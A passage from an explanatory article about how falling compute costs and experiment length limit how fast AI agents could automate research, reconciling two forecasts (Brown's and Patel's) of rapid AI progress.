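If costs keep falling, an expensive parallel run can show what a cheaper model will do later. If they fall tenfold a year, the estimated $6.5 million cost of the Navier–Stokes run would drop to $6,500 in three years, and a company could then do a thousand runs of that quality for the price of one today. The Navier–Stokes run is a weaker guide to AI research where progress depends on experiments. Agents can work out a proof by reasoning alone, but researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new method works, and cheaper thinking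 doesn't shorten that training.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Brown's argument is about overnight change and Patel's forecast covers months and years. If each round of research took 88 hours, about 100 rounds could run in sequence in a year. That would rule out an overnight explosion but still allow very fast progress. If each round needed a three-week experiment, only 17 would fit in a year, and Patel's forecast would depend much more on how much researchers could learn from experiments run in parallel.
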